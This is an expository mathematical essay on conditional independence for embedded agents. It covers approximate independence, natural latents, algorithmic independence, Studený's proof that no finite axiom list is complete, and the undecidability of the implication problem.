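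Conditional mutual information is also an average, so a small value can hide a strong dependence in a rare case. Suppose an agent takes the right-hand road once in a thousand trips, and its motor is equally likely to be sound or damaged. The motor's condition determines whether the agent arrives on time on the right-hand road but makes no difference on the left-hand road. Given the road, the motor and the arrival share 0.001 bits on average. An agent that ignored dependences below 0.01 bits would leave out the motor, even when considering whether to go right. In general, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/P(z) when Z = z, so the guarantee is weakest for the acts the agent is least likely to take.

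### A memory that is almost exact

Real memories make mistakes, so one might hope that the failure of intersection for exact copies never matters in practice. Suppose the memory M miscopies the sensor's reading S 1% of the time, at random. The sensor matches the door W with probability 0.9, and the memory now matches it with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. Since the memory gets all its information about the door from the sensor,

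I(W; M | S) = 0

I(W; S | M) = I(W; S) − I(W; M) = 0.531 − 0.506 = 0.025 bits

Both premises of intersection are nearly true, yet the sensor and the memory together still give 0.531 bits about the door. A better memory makes the premises more accurate and leaves the conclusion just as wrong:

| Copying errors | Bits S adds, given M | Bits M adds, given S | Bits from S and M together |
|---|---|---|---|
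| 10% | 0.211 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.531 |
| one in a million | 0.0000025 | 0 | 0.531 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

In every row but the last, all combinations of values are possible. The exact axiom therefore holds, but only because the noise makes one of its premises very slightly false. With an error rate of one in a million, the agent would need millions of readings to see even a few mistakes. Until then, its records would look like those of an agent with an exact memory.

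Assuming that all probabilities are positive doesn't produce a bound either. Suppose there were a fixed λ such that, for every strictly positive distribution, the error in intersection's conclusion was at most λ times the errors in its premises. Any distribution over finitely many values is a limit of strictly positive ones, and mutual information changes continuously with the probabilities, so the same bound would hold for every distribution. But for the exact memory, the premises have no error and the conclusion has an error of 0.531 bits. A bound exists if every combination of values has probability at least some fixed p > 0, but its factor grows without limit as p shrinks.

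Composition has the same problem. In the exclusive or with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, one premise holds exactly, the other fails by 0.0003 bits, and the conclusion fails by 1 bit.

Of the other two relations, structural independence has no degrees. Once a model includes a separate source of copying errors, the sensor is relevant to the door given the memory, even if those errors happen only once in a billion readings. Causal irrelevance does satisfy an approximate version of intersection, because the earlier proof, which changes X and then W, still works. If the first change moves Y by at most ε₁ and the second by at most ε₂, the two together move it by at most ε₁ + ε₂.

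### Which exact implications have approximate versions?

Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, study this question for implications of any kind. Suppose certain independences, when they hold exactly, imply another. The implication relaxes with factor λ if, in every distribution, the error in the conclusion is at most λ times the sum of the errors in the premises. The paper also covers functional dependence, where the error in "Y determines X" is H(X|Y), the bits of uncertainty about X that remain once Y is known.

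If every premise is either a functional dependence or an independence that mentions all n variables, a factor of n²/4 is enough. When such premises imply a functional dependence, a factor of 1 is enough. More generally, an implication has a finite factor if it follows from the Shannon inequalities (adding variables never reduces entropy, and conditional mutual information is never negative). This covers everything the semigraphoid axioms can derive. The proven upper bound on the factor is (2ⁿ)!, about 21 trillion for four variables, but the worst example Kenig and Suciu give needs only a factor of 3.

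Some implications hold in every distribution but have no factor. Kenig and Suciu take their example from Kaced and Romashchenko, who study such cases in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (2012). The example could describe an agent's control panel, where a main lamp D and a backup lamp C report on a door B that is open half the time. In normal mode, the backup lamp stays dark, and the main lamp lights when the door is open. The panel is in backup mode 2% of the time, regardless of whether the door is open. In that mode, the main lamp stays dark, and the backup lamp lights when the door is closed.

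The mode is exactly independent of the door, and the two lamps are exactly independent given the mode and also given the door. The door and the backup lamp are almost independent given the main lamp, with only 0.0003 bits of conditional mutual information. If all four independences held exactly, the two lamps would have to be independent. Instead they share about 0.01 bits, 34 times the error in the premises. If backup mode were ten times rarer, the ratio would be nearly 350, so no fixed multiple of the error in the premises bounds the error in the conclusion.

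This failure is milder than that of intersection, because the error in the conclusion still goes to zero. When the other three premises are exact, an inequality that František Matúš proved in 2007 gives

I(C;D) ≤ (k−1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C)

for every positive whole number k. A larger k shrinks the last term but multiplies the error in the fourth premise. The best choice of k gives a bound proportional to roughly the square root of that error, so the agent has to make the premise a hundred times more accurate to make the bound ten times smaller.

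Kenig and Suciu prove that this is typical. For any ε > 0, there is a factor λ such that the conclusion's error is at most λ times the premises' errors plus ε times the entropy of all the variables. Their theorem requires the implication to hold for limits of entropies as well as for entropies. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities*, show that some information inequalities that hold under exact independences fail in such limits. They warn that these inequalities "might be misleading in practice-oriented applications".

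### An algebra of diagrams

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, have built a calculus that keeps track of such errors. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* takes a distribution P as given and uses directed acyclic graphs to state facts about it. The error of a graph is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far P is from the product that the graph describes:

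D( P ‖ ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) ) = Σ I(Xᵢ; earlier variables | parents of Xᵢ)

This is the total error in the graph's local facts. The main rules are:

- Re-rooting: a chain can start from any of its nodes, and its error stays the same.
- Joint independence: if each of n variables shares at most ε bits with all the others, treating them all as independent has an error of at most nε.
- Frankenstein: if one ordering of the variables suits two graphs, we can take each variable's parents from either graph. The new error is at most the sum of the old ones.
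- Transfer: if a graph fits a model Q exactly, and the divergence of P from Q is at most ε, then the graph fits P with an error of at most ε.
- Bookkeeping: if every distribution that fits one graph exactly also fits a second, then the second graph's error for P is no larger than the first's.

The bookkeeping rule gives the bound stated earlier on the conditional independences that d-separation finds. Wentworth and Lorell originally had several such rules, one of which was wrong, and replaced them with this one in 2024.

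Another rule, stitching, is useful for modeling an agent inside its world. Suppose one graph describes a control system's internals, another describes its environment, and both include its sensors and actuators. We can join the two graphs if the sensors and actuators form a Markov blanket between the internals and the environment, a single ordering of the variables is consistent with both graphs, and no sensor or actuator has parents in both the internals and the environment. The error of the joined graph is at most the sum of the two graphs' errors and the number of bits that leak past the blanket.

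These rules rest on the chain rule and the non-negativity of divergence. Re-rooting corresponds to symmetry, and the others combine independences as decomposition, weak union and contraction do. None requires intersection, composition or positive probabilities, so they apply to an agent with an exact memory.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell developed the calculus for their work on when two agents with different internal models share concepts. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the observed variables, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two observables X₁ and X₂ if it satisfies two conditions:

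- Mediation: X₁ ⊥ X₂ | Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ determines Λ, and so does X₂.

The temperature of a gas is approximately natural over two distant chunks of it, because either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature accurately and, given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide no evidence about the details of the other.

Intersection would rule out non-constant natural latents. Redundancy makes both of its premises true of Λ, X₁ and X₂, so Λ would have to be independent of X₁ and X₂ together. Since X₁ and X₂ determine Λ, it would have to be constant. When an exact natural latent exists, it carries the same information as C, the common part of X₁ and X₂, which measures how badly intersection fails.

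The central theorem says that a mediator determines anything redundant. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and each of them determines another latent Λ′, then Λ also determines Λ′. With errors, this becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Learning X₁ would reduce the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ by I(X₁; Λ′ | Λ). The uncertainty left would be at most the uncertainty about Λ′ given X₁ alone, which is the second term on the right. By decomposition, I(X₁; Λ′ | Λ) is at most I(X₁; X₂, Λ′ | Λ), which the chain rule splits into the first term and a remainder no larger than the third. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a similar algebraic proof without graphs.

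Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether most tosses were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own majority, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. (The true figure is about 0.04.)

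The theorem also shows when one agent's concept is guaranteed to have a translation into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's would have to be a function of each.

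A looser definition replaces redundancy with Λ ⊥ X₁ | X₂ and Λ ⊥ X₂ | X₁, which are the two premises of intersection. *calculating natural latents via resampling* describes this condition as each observable mediating between the latent and the rest. A latent that satisfies both this condition and mediation is a stochastic natural latent. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests an example with temperature, a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Suppose the mirror fogs and goose pimples disappear above the same threshold temperature. Once one sign is known, the other gives no further evidence about the temperature, but neither sign determines it. Each sign determines whether the temperature is above the threshold, and this coarser variable meets the stricter definition.

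If a stochastic natural latent is exact, there is always a coarser, deterministic natural latent. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof of the same result for approximate latents. One step replaced the latent with a fresh sample drawn given only one of the observables. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report that this step can increase the error without limit, which is a fatal flaw in the proof. The step does work if one measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* shows. So whether an approximate rule is valid can depend on how one measures the error.

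In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with the help of AI models and checked by the proof assistant Lean, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that for any two variables X and Y with finitely many values, and any latent V, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ 1771 · [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ]

Other researchers soon reduced the constant to 96, proved that it must be at least 1.948, and extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The last two terms on the right are the errors in intersection's premises. The theorem therefore shows that when those premises nearly hold and V nearly mediates, X and Y nearly have a common part that accounts for their dependence, but it doesn't show that intersection itself holds approximately.

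The theorem bounds only the sum of the three errors. It can't guarantee a Γ that mediates at least as well as V and has a redundancy error within a fixed multiple of V's. Suppose X is a fair bit, Y is a copy of X with occasional errors, and V equals X with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. V mediates slightly better than a constant, so Γ can't be constant. Any Γ that varies has a redundancy error at least 100 times V's, and this ratio grows as the probability that V equals X shrinks.

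In the example of the nearly exact memory, the door is not a natural latent over the sensor and the memory. Given the door, the sensor and the memory still share about 0.41 bits, because the memory copies the sensor's errors. The reading is a natural latent, with a total error of 0.08 bits. An agent that looks for what its own parts have in common may therefore find its records instead of what they record.

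### Comparing single objects

So far independence has required a probability distribution, but an embedded agent may need to compare things that exist only once, such as its own program and another robot's. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, define a form of independence for single objects. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x and halts. As *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) explains, the algorithmic information that x contains about y is

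I(x : y) = K(y) − K(y | x*)

where x* is the shortest program for x. The strings are algorithmically independent if having x* hardly shortens the description of y.

This relation is symmetric up to an additive constant. It also obeys a chain rule, up to a constant if one conditions on the strings' shortest programs, or up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the strings' length if one conditions on the strings themselves. The semigraphoid axioms therefore hold approximately, with each use of the chain rule adding a small error. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that its proofs carry over to this setting almost unchanged. Intersection still fails for a long log and two exact backups, and composition still fails for a long message encrypted with a random string.

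Algorithmic independence can detect a connection that probabilistic independence does not. If an agent is certain of its own program and knows that another robot runs the same one, both programs are constants in its probability distribution, so their Shannon mutual information is zero. Their algorithmic mutual information is the complexity of the program, which may be millions of bits. This doesn't work for a single act, such as choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, because the choice takes only one bit to describe, which is too little to distinguish from the additive constants.

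Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on running time. A short program can print a million digits of π, so two copies of those digits have almost no algorithmic information in common. But an agent without time to calculate the digits would learn a lot about one copy from seeing the other.

Janzing and Schölkopf use the relation to build causal graphs of single objects. In the form given by *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021), their algorithmic Markov condition is

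K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | shortest program for the parents of xⱼ), up to a constant

For example, if one scribe copies a manuscript and another copies that copy, the shortest description of all three texts consists of the original and the changes each scribe made. Because algorithmic information is symmetric, the condition also holds for the reversed chain, just as re-rooting leaves a graph's error unchanged. To find the direction in cases that do involve distributions, Janzing and Schölkopf add the principle that the shortest description of the joint distribution should consist of separate descriptions of the mechanisms. An agent would then prefer the direction with the shorter total description.

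No program can compute K for every string, so Janzing and Schölkopf also discuss decidable substitutes. An obvious substitute is the size of a compressed file, but this needn't obey the chain rule even approximately. For example, gzip detects repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes, so by this measure a long random file would be independent of an exact copy of itself.

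## Can any finite list of axioms be complete?

The axioms let an agent derive new independences from ones it already knows. But an independence could follow from what the agent knows without being derivable using these axioms.

A rule is sound if its conclusion holds in every distribution in which its premises hold. A list of sound rules is complete if it can be used to derive every independence that follows from any given set of independences. The implication problem is to decide whether a given set of independences implies another one. A complete finite list would solve it, because a program could apply the rules until nothing new appeared, and it would eventually stop because a given set of variables has only finitely many independence statements.

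Such a list would also determine which relations are possible. Suppose a relation obeys every rule on a complete list. For each independence missing from the relation, some distribution has all of the relation's independences but not the missing one, since otherwise the missing one would follow from the rules. We can combine these distributions by drawing independently from each and letting every variable consist of its values in all the draws. An independence holds in the combined distribution exactly when it holds in each of the originals, so the combined distribution has the relation's independences and no others.

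### A rule that the axioms miss

Pearl and Paz conjectured that the semigraphoid axioms were complete, and Pearl thought that adding intersection would make them complete for strictly positive distributions. Milan Studený, a mathematician in Prague, refuted both conjectures in 1989. He explains his practical interest in the question in *Attempts at Axiomatic Description of Conditional Independence*. The builders of an expert system could ask specialists directly which symptoms are independent. With a full description of the possible relations, they could check whether different specialists' answers contradict one another.

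The rule he found concerns four variables and two lists of independences:

- A ⊥ B, A ⊥ B | C,D, C ⊥ D | A and C ⊥ D | B
- C ⊥ D, C ⊥ D | A,B, A ⊥ B | C and A ⊥ B | D

If everything on one list is true, so is everything on the other. To see why, write H for entropy and add up the four conditional mutual informations for the first list. Most terms cancel, which leaves

H(A,C) + H(A,D) + H(B,C) + H(B,D) − H(A,B) − H(C,D) − H(A,B,C,D)

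Swapping the pair A, B with the pair C, D leaves this total unchanged but turns the first list into the second, so both lists have the same total. Since mutual information is never negative, one list is all zeros exactly when the other is.

In 1992 Studený proved that no finite list of axioms is complete, so adding this rule and finitely many others to the axioms would not repair the conjecture.

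### Rules that go round a cycle

Suppose an agent has three records of the state of a door. The first adds nothing about the door once the agent has read the second, the second adds nothing once it has read the third, and the third adds nothing once it has read the first. Then the same holds with the records in each pair swapped. For example, the second adds nothing about the door once the agent has read the first.

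In general, let Y₁, …, Yₙ be variables arranged in a cycle, so that Yₙ₊₁ means Y₁. If X ⊥ Yᵢ | Yᵢ₊₁ for every i, then X ⊥ Yᵢ₊₁ | Yᵢ for every i. The proof uses the chain rule to split I(X; Yᵢ,Yᵢ₊₁) in its two possible orders:

I(X;Yᵢ) + I(X;Yᵢ₊₁|Yᵢ) = I(X;Yᵢ₊₁) + I(X;Yᵢ|Yᵢ₊₁)

If we add up these equations for all i, the first terms on the left and on the right are the same n numbers in a different order, so they cancel:

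Σ I(X;Yᵢ₊₁|Yᵢ) = Σ I(X;Yᵢ|Yᵢ₊₁)

If the premises hold, the right side is zero, so every term on the left must be zero too. The equation also gives an approximate version with no loss, because the total error in the conclusions equals the total error in the premises.

If X ⊥ Yᵢ | Yᵢ₊₁, then Yᵢ₊₁ gives at least as many bits about X as Yᵢ does. The number of bits therefore never decreases around the cycle, and since it must return to its starting value, it stays constant.

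The argument needs every premise. Let X be the state of the door, which is open half the time, and let Y₃ be a sensor reading of X that is wrong 10% of the time. Y₂ is a copy of Y₃ with 10% of its entries wrong, and Y₁ is a copy of Y₂ with the same error rate. These variables form a noisy chain, X → Y₃ → Y₂ → Y₁, in which Y₃, Y₂ and Y₁ provide 0.53, 0.32 and 0.20 bits of information about X, respectively.

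| Premise | Error in bits | Conclusion | Error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ⊥ Y₁ \| Y₂ | 0 | X ⊥ Y₂ \| Y₁ | 0.12 |
| X ⊥ Y₂ \| Y₃ | 0 | X ⊥ Y₃ \| Y₂ | 0.21 |
| X ⊥ Y₃ \| Y₁ | 0.33 | X ⊥ Y₁ \| Y₃ | 0 |

Two of the premises hold, but two of the conclusions fail. More generally, in a chain of any length, n − 1 of the premises hold and n − 1 of the conclusions fail.

### Why no finite list is enough

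The noisy chain shows that a cyclic rule needs all of its premises, but not that we need the rule. Shorter rules might still reach the conclusion in steps, by first deriving intermediate independences from a few of the premises, just as the semigraphoid axioms derive long d-separations from local facts. To exclude this possibility, we need to show that any n − 1 of the premises imply nothing new. That requires a distribution in which those n − 1 independences hold and no others do, except those that follow by symmetry.

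Nooitgedagt's thesis *Conditional Independence* (2008), which reworks Studený's proof, builds such a distribution by combining simpler ones side by side. The noisy chain can replace two of the thesis's three component distributions. It satisfies the n − 1 premises, makes every pair of variables dependent and, for each remaining premise, violates every other independence among X, Yᵢ and Yᵢ₊₁.

The other ingredient removes the remaining unwanted independences. It gives each variable in a group of three or four a fair bit, with an even number of 1s slightly more likely than an odd number. Any smaller group of these bits is independent, but an independence statement that involves the whole group is false if it has members of the group on both sides. The construction repeats this for every group of four variables, and for every group of three except X, Yᵢ and Yᵢ₊₁ for each remaining premise. Combined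 with the chain, this leaves exactly the n − 1 premises.

Suppose that some finite list of sound rules is complete, and that the longest rule on it has m premises. Take a cycle with n premises, where n is greater than m. Any rule on the list uses at most m of these premises, so it leaves out at least one. The others all hold in the distribution just described. Because the rule is sound, its conclusion also holds there, so it must be one of the premises or a mirror image of one. The rules therefore produce only the premises and their mirror images. But the cyclic conclusions also follow from the premises, so the list is not complete.

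No finite list is complete even if we consider only distributions that obey all six axioms, including intersection and composition. The combined distribution obeys intersection because it gives every combination of values positive probability. It obeys composition because no two of the n − 1 independences have the form that composition combines.

The conjecture does hold, however, for rules with at most two premises. Studený (2013), in *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations of Stochastic Conditional Independence Models*, first published in 1994, proved that the semigraphoid axioms can derive every such rule that is sound. An agent that combines only two known independences at a time, without reusing the results, can therefore reach every sound conclusion with these four axioms. The cyclic rule for three records has the fewest premises a missing rule can have.

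The cyclic rules also hold for structural independence, because if their premises are true in every distribution a model allows, so is their conclusion. The five axioms that Garrabrant proved for factored spaces don't imply the cyclic rules, since none of the five yields anything new from the premises of a cycle of three or more. His list is therefore incomplete for structural independence too.

### Normal variables, databases and graphs

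Studený's theorem leaves open whether a finite list might be complete for some special kind of variable. Jointly normal variables look promising because they obey so many extra rules. But Sullivant (2007), in *Gaussian conditional independence relations have no finite complete characterization*, found another family of cyclic rules for them. For n ≥ 4 variables in a cycle, the premises are

X₁ ⊥ X₂ | X₃, X₂ ⊥ X₃ | X₄, …, Xₙ ⊥ X₁ | X₂

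and the conclusion is that each variable is independent of the next with nothing given.

Sullivant's proof uses algebraic geometry, but a short argument with correlations also works. For normal variables, the first premise says that the correlation between X₁ and X₂ equals the correlation between X₁ and X₃ times the correlation between X₂ and X₃. If no variable is an exact linear function of the others, every correlation is strictly between −1 and 1. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is then weaker than the one between X₂ and X₃, unless both are zero. The same holds at each step around the cycle, and correlations can't keep getting stronger and still return to their starting value, so all of them must be zero. Sullivant also gives a normal distribution that satisfies all but one of the premises and none of the conclusions.

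Restricting the variables to two values doesn't make a finite list complete either, at least in a closely related sense. Fixing some variables and ignoring others leaves a smaller independence pattern. *Classes of Gaussian, Discrete and Binary Representable Independence Models Have No Finite Characterization* (Šimeček, 2006) shows that no finite set of forbidden smaller patterns picks out the independence patterns of normal, discrete or two-valued variables.

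The embedded multivalued dependency is the database counterpart of conditional independence. Y and Z are independent given X in this sense if, whenever a value of X appears with a value of Y in one row and with a value of Z in another, some row contains all three values. A database table lists possible combinations of values without their probabilities, so it could represent an agent that tracks only possibilities.

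The semigraphoid axioms hold for these dependencies, but Hannula (2023), in *Conditional independence on semiring relations*, notes that Studený's four-variable rule does not. For example, suppose switches A and B can be in any combination of positions. If both are up, lamp C may or may not be lit. If both are down, lamp D may or may not be lit. Otherwise both lamps are dark. All four independences on the first list hold in terms of what is possible. When both lamps are dark, say, every combination of switch positions is still possible. But C ⊥ D is false, because a lit lamp C rules out a lit lamp D. With probabilities, the four independences would not all hold. If the switches are independent to begin with, seeing two dark lamps makes it more likely that the switches are in different positions, so they are no longer independent given the lamps.

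No finite list of axioms is complete for databases either. *Independence Logic and Abstract Independence Relations* (2014) credits this result to Parker and Parsaye-Ghomi, who proved it before Studený proved his result for probability. *On Axiomatization of Probabilistic Conditional Independencies* (2013) uses the link with databases to give another proof of Studený's result.

Relations that come from directed acyclic graphs are worse still. Sanjiang Li (2008), in *Causal models have no complete axiomatic characterization*, shows that no set of axioms picks out these relations, even if the set is infinite. The reason has to do with hidden variables. Suppose two doors each have a sensor, and the same room temperature disturbs both sensors:

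left door → left sensor ← temperature → right sensor ← right door

An agent that doesn't model the temperature sees four variables. Any axiom that holds for all five variables also holds for these four, so their independences obey every axiom that d-separation obeys. Yet no graph on the four variables has exactly those independences. The two sensors are dependent whatever else the agent knows, so such a graph would need an arrow between them. The left door is independent of the right sensor, so the left sensor must be a collider, with the arrow pointing to it from the right sensor. The same argument for the right door requires the arrow to point the other way.

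The axioms therefore can't express that a relation comes from a graph with nothing hidden, and an agent smaller than its world always has something hidden. Undirected graphs don't have this problem, because one can hide a node and connect its neighbours. Pearl and Paz gave a complete list of five axioms for them. One of the five has a conclusion of the form "this or that", and Sanjiang Li wrote that it was unknown whether rules of this form could give a finite list for probability. Studený's argument shows that they can't, because the distribution with n − 1 premises must satisfy one of the options, and that option is then already among the premises.

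### No algorithm decides what follows

Instead of relying on a list of rules, a program can search for counterexamples. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) explains that when the number of values per variable is fixed, whether a counterexample exists is a question of arithmetic about the probabilities, which an algorithm can answer. A program that keeps increasing the number of values will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but will otherwise search forever.

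In *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, Cheuk Ting Li (2022) proved that the implication problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every input. His proof translates a problem already known to be undecidable into independences. That problem is to decide whether some given equations between sequences of operations imply another equation in every finite system.

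The translation starts from three variables that are pairwise independent, but any two determine the third, like two random digits and the last digit of their sum. Li arranges seven variables in six overlapping triples of this kind and requires three of the seven to be fully independent. These conditions force the variables to behave like three numbers, their three pairwise sums and their total, in some finite system with addition. More variables then encode operations on that system.

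Every such triple violates composition, as the exclusive or does, so Li's translation doesn't work for structural independence. His theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an algorithm can decide which structural independences imply which others.

*On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (Kühne and Yashfe, 2022) gave a second proof at about the same time. It uses matroids, which generalise the idea of linear independence among vectors. A matroid assigns a rank to every subset of its elements, and the problem is to decide whether any random variables have entropies proportional to these ranks. Kühne and Yashfe show that no algorithm can always decide this. An algorithm for the implication problem could be used to decide it, so no such algorithm exists either. Their result also applies to schemes like the one that spreads a plan over 20 wires. Suppose we choose which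 groups of wires should reveal the plan and want all other groups to reveal nothing. No algorithm can always decide whether this is possible when each wire carries only as much data as the plan itself.

Undecidability also means that no program can print a complete infinite list of rules, although Studený showed that such a list exists. If a program could print it, another could derive the list's consequences one by one while a third searched for counterexamples. For every question, one of those two would eventually find the answer, so the problem would be decidable. For database tables that may be infinite, a program can print a complete list, though the problem is still undecidable.

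Implication between approximate independences is also undecidable. This follows from *On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* (Yashfe, 2025), which proved that no algorithm can recognise which assignments of entropies are limits of possible ones.

The problem is decidable if there is a known limit on the number of values each variable can take, although deciding it can take a very long time. A real agent's own variables might have such limits, but the agent would also need limits for the variables that describe the rest of the world. *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (2021) shows that the problem is undecidable if only one variable has a limit. When an implication fails, the smallest counterexample can be enormous. No computable formula limits its size, because a program could then decide the problem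 by searching up to that limit.

### Combining two graphs

These results may seem remote from practice because the proofs need long, artificial lists of independences. The problem never arises with a single graph, because d-separation quickly finds every independence the graph implies.

But Li (2024), in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, shows that two graphs are enough. Li has in mind two agents who each represent their knowledge by a graph over the same variables and want to combine what they know. A simplified version of one of Li's examples shows why they can't just pool their separate conclusions. One agent knows the chain door → sensor → memory. The other has no idea what the memory depends on but knows that the sensor is broken, so its graph has no arrow between the door and the sensor:

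door → memory ← sensor

Together, the graphs imply that the door is independent of the memory, by contraction and decomposition. Neither graph implies this by itself.

In this case the axioms are enough, but Li proves that no algorithm can determine in general what two graphs jointly imply, even for questions about single variables. The agents therefore can't always merge their graphs into one, and they can't merge them into any other data structure that answers every such question correctly. Li also shows how to construct two graphs and an independence that they imply if and only if a certain computer program never halts. The program does run forever, but the usual axioms of set theory can't prove this if they are consistent. (The graphs would be enormous.)

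The two graphs could also belong to a single agent. An agent made of parts might learn one from its sensors and get the other from its designers. It can use either graph efficiently, but there is no general method for finding everything that follows from both together.

### Where complete axioms exist

Complete lists do exist for several restricted kinds of statement. *Contribution of František Matúš to the Research on Conditional Independence* (Studený, 2020) surveys some found by Matúš, whose inequality appeared in the section on approximate independence. Geiger and Pearl independently found some of the others.

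- Unconditional independence: symmetry, decomposition, and the rule that if X ⊥ Y and (X,Y) ⊥ Z, then X ⊥ (Y,Z).
- Functional dependence: X determines every part of X. If X determines Y and Y determines Z, then X determines Z. If X determines Y and also Z, then it determines the pair.
- Independences that mention every variable in the model: the four semigraphoid axioms can derive whatever these imply.
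- Relations in which learning more never destroys an independence: the semigraphoid axioms, strong union, and the rule that if X ⊥ Y | Z,W and X ⊥ Y | V,W and Z ⊥ V | W, then X ⊥ Y | W.

Matúš also covered unconditional independence statements in which a variable is independent of itself. These require one more axiom, namely that a variable independent of itself is independent of everything.

Each restriction excludes something an embedded agent needs. Unconditional independence can't express what becomes irrelevant after an observation. Functional dependence covers exact memories but not noisy sensors. Statements that mention every variable are awkward for an agent that keeps adding variables to its model. The last restriction rules out colliders.

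Another option is to restrict the number of variables. For any fixed number, there are finitely many independence statements and therefore finitely many implications between them, so a finite complete list exists, but finding it is difficult. Matúš completed the classification for four discrete variables in the 1990s, which settled which patterns of independence can occur. That covers a model with the door, the sensor, the memory and the action, but not one that also includes the sensor's error bit. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (February 2026) reports that the classification still goes no further than four variables. Li's theorem implies that no algorithm can produce the complete list for every number of variables.

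Matúš proved that even with just the four semigraphoid axioms, the length of the shortest derivation of one independence from others can grow exponentially with the number of variables, if each step deals with single pairs of variables.

### What axioms can and cannot establish about an agent

A theorist may want to leave open what an agent's beliefs are like and assume only that its relation of relevance is a semigraphoid. Everything the theorist then proves from the axioms is true of any agent whose beliefs form a probability distribution, because every distribution satisfies them. But the axioms also admit patterns that no distribution has, so they can't define the relation. One such pattern, the premises of a cyclic rule without its conclusions, obeys all six axioms.

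The difference matters when a theorist wants to show that a certain kind of agent is possible. Suppose someone describes an agent with three records. The first adds nothing to the second, the second adds nothing to the third, and the third adds nothing to the first, but the first does add something to the third. The description is consistent with the axioms, but no such agent exists. To prove that an agent is possible, the theorist has to give a model of it, such as a distribution, a factored space or a set of mechanisms.

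Bonet's calculus for causal irrelevance is complete for models without loops, but it relies on a special rule of inference, so it isn't an ordinary finite list of axioms.

The agent faces the same limits as the theorist. If it applies sound rules to true premises, it never ignores anything relevant, but whatever algorithm it runs, it will sometimes fail to recognise that a variable is irrelevant. It can then consult the variable anyway, which takes time but doesn't harm its predictions. The agent faces a harder problem when its own parts report independences and dependences and it tries to determine whether all the reports can be true together. Studený hoped to answer this question for expert systems, but no program can answer it in every case.
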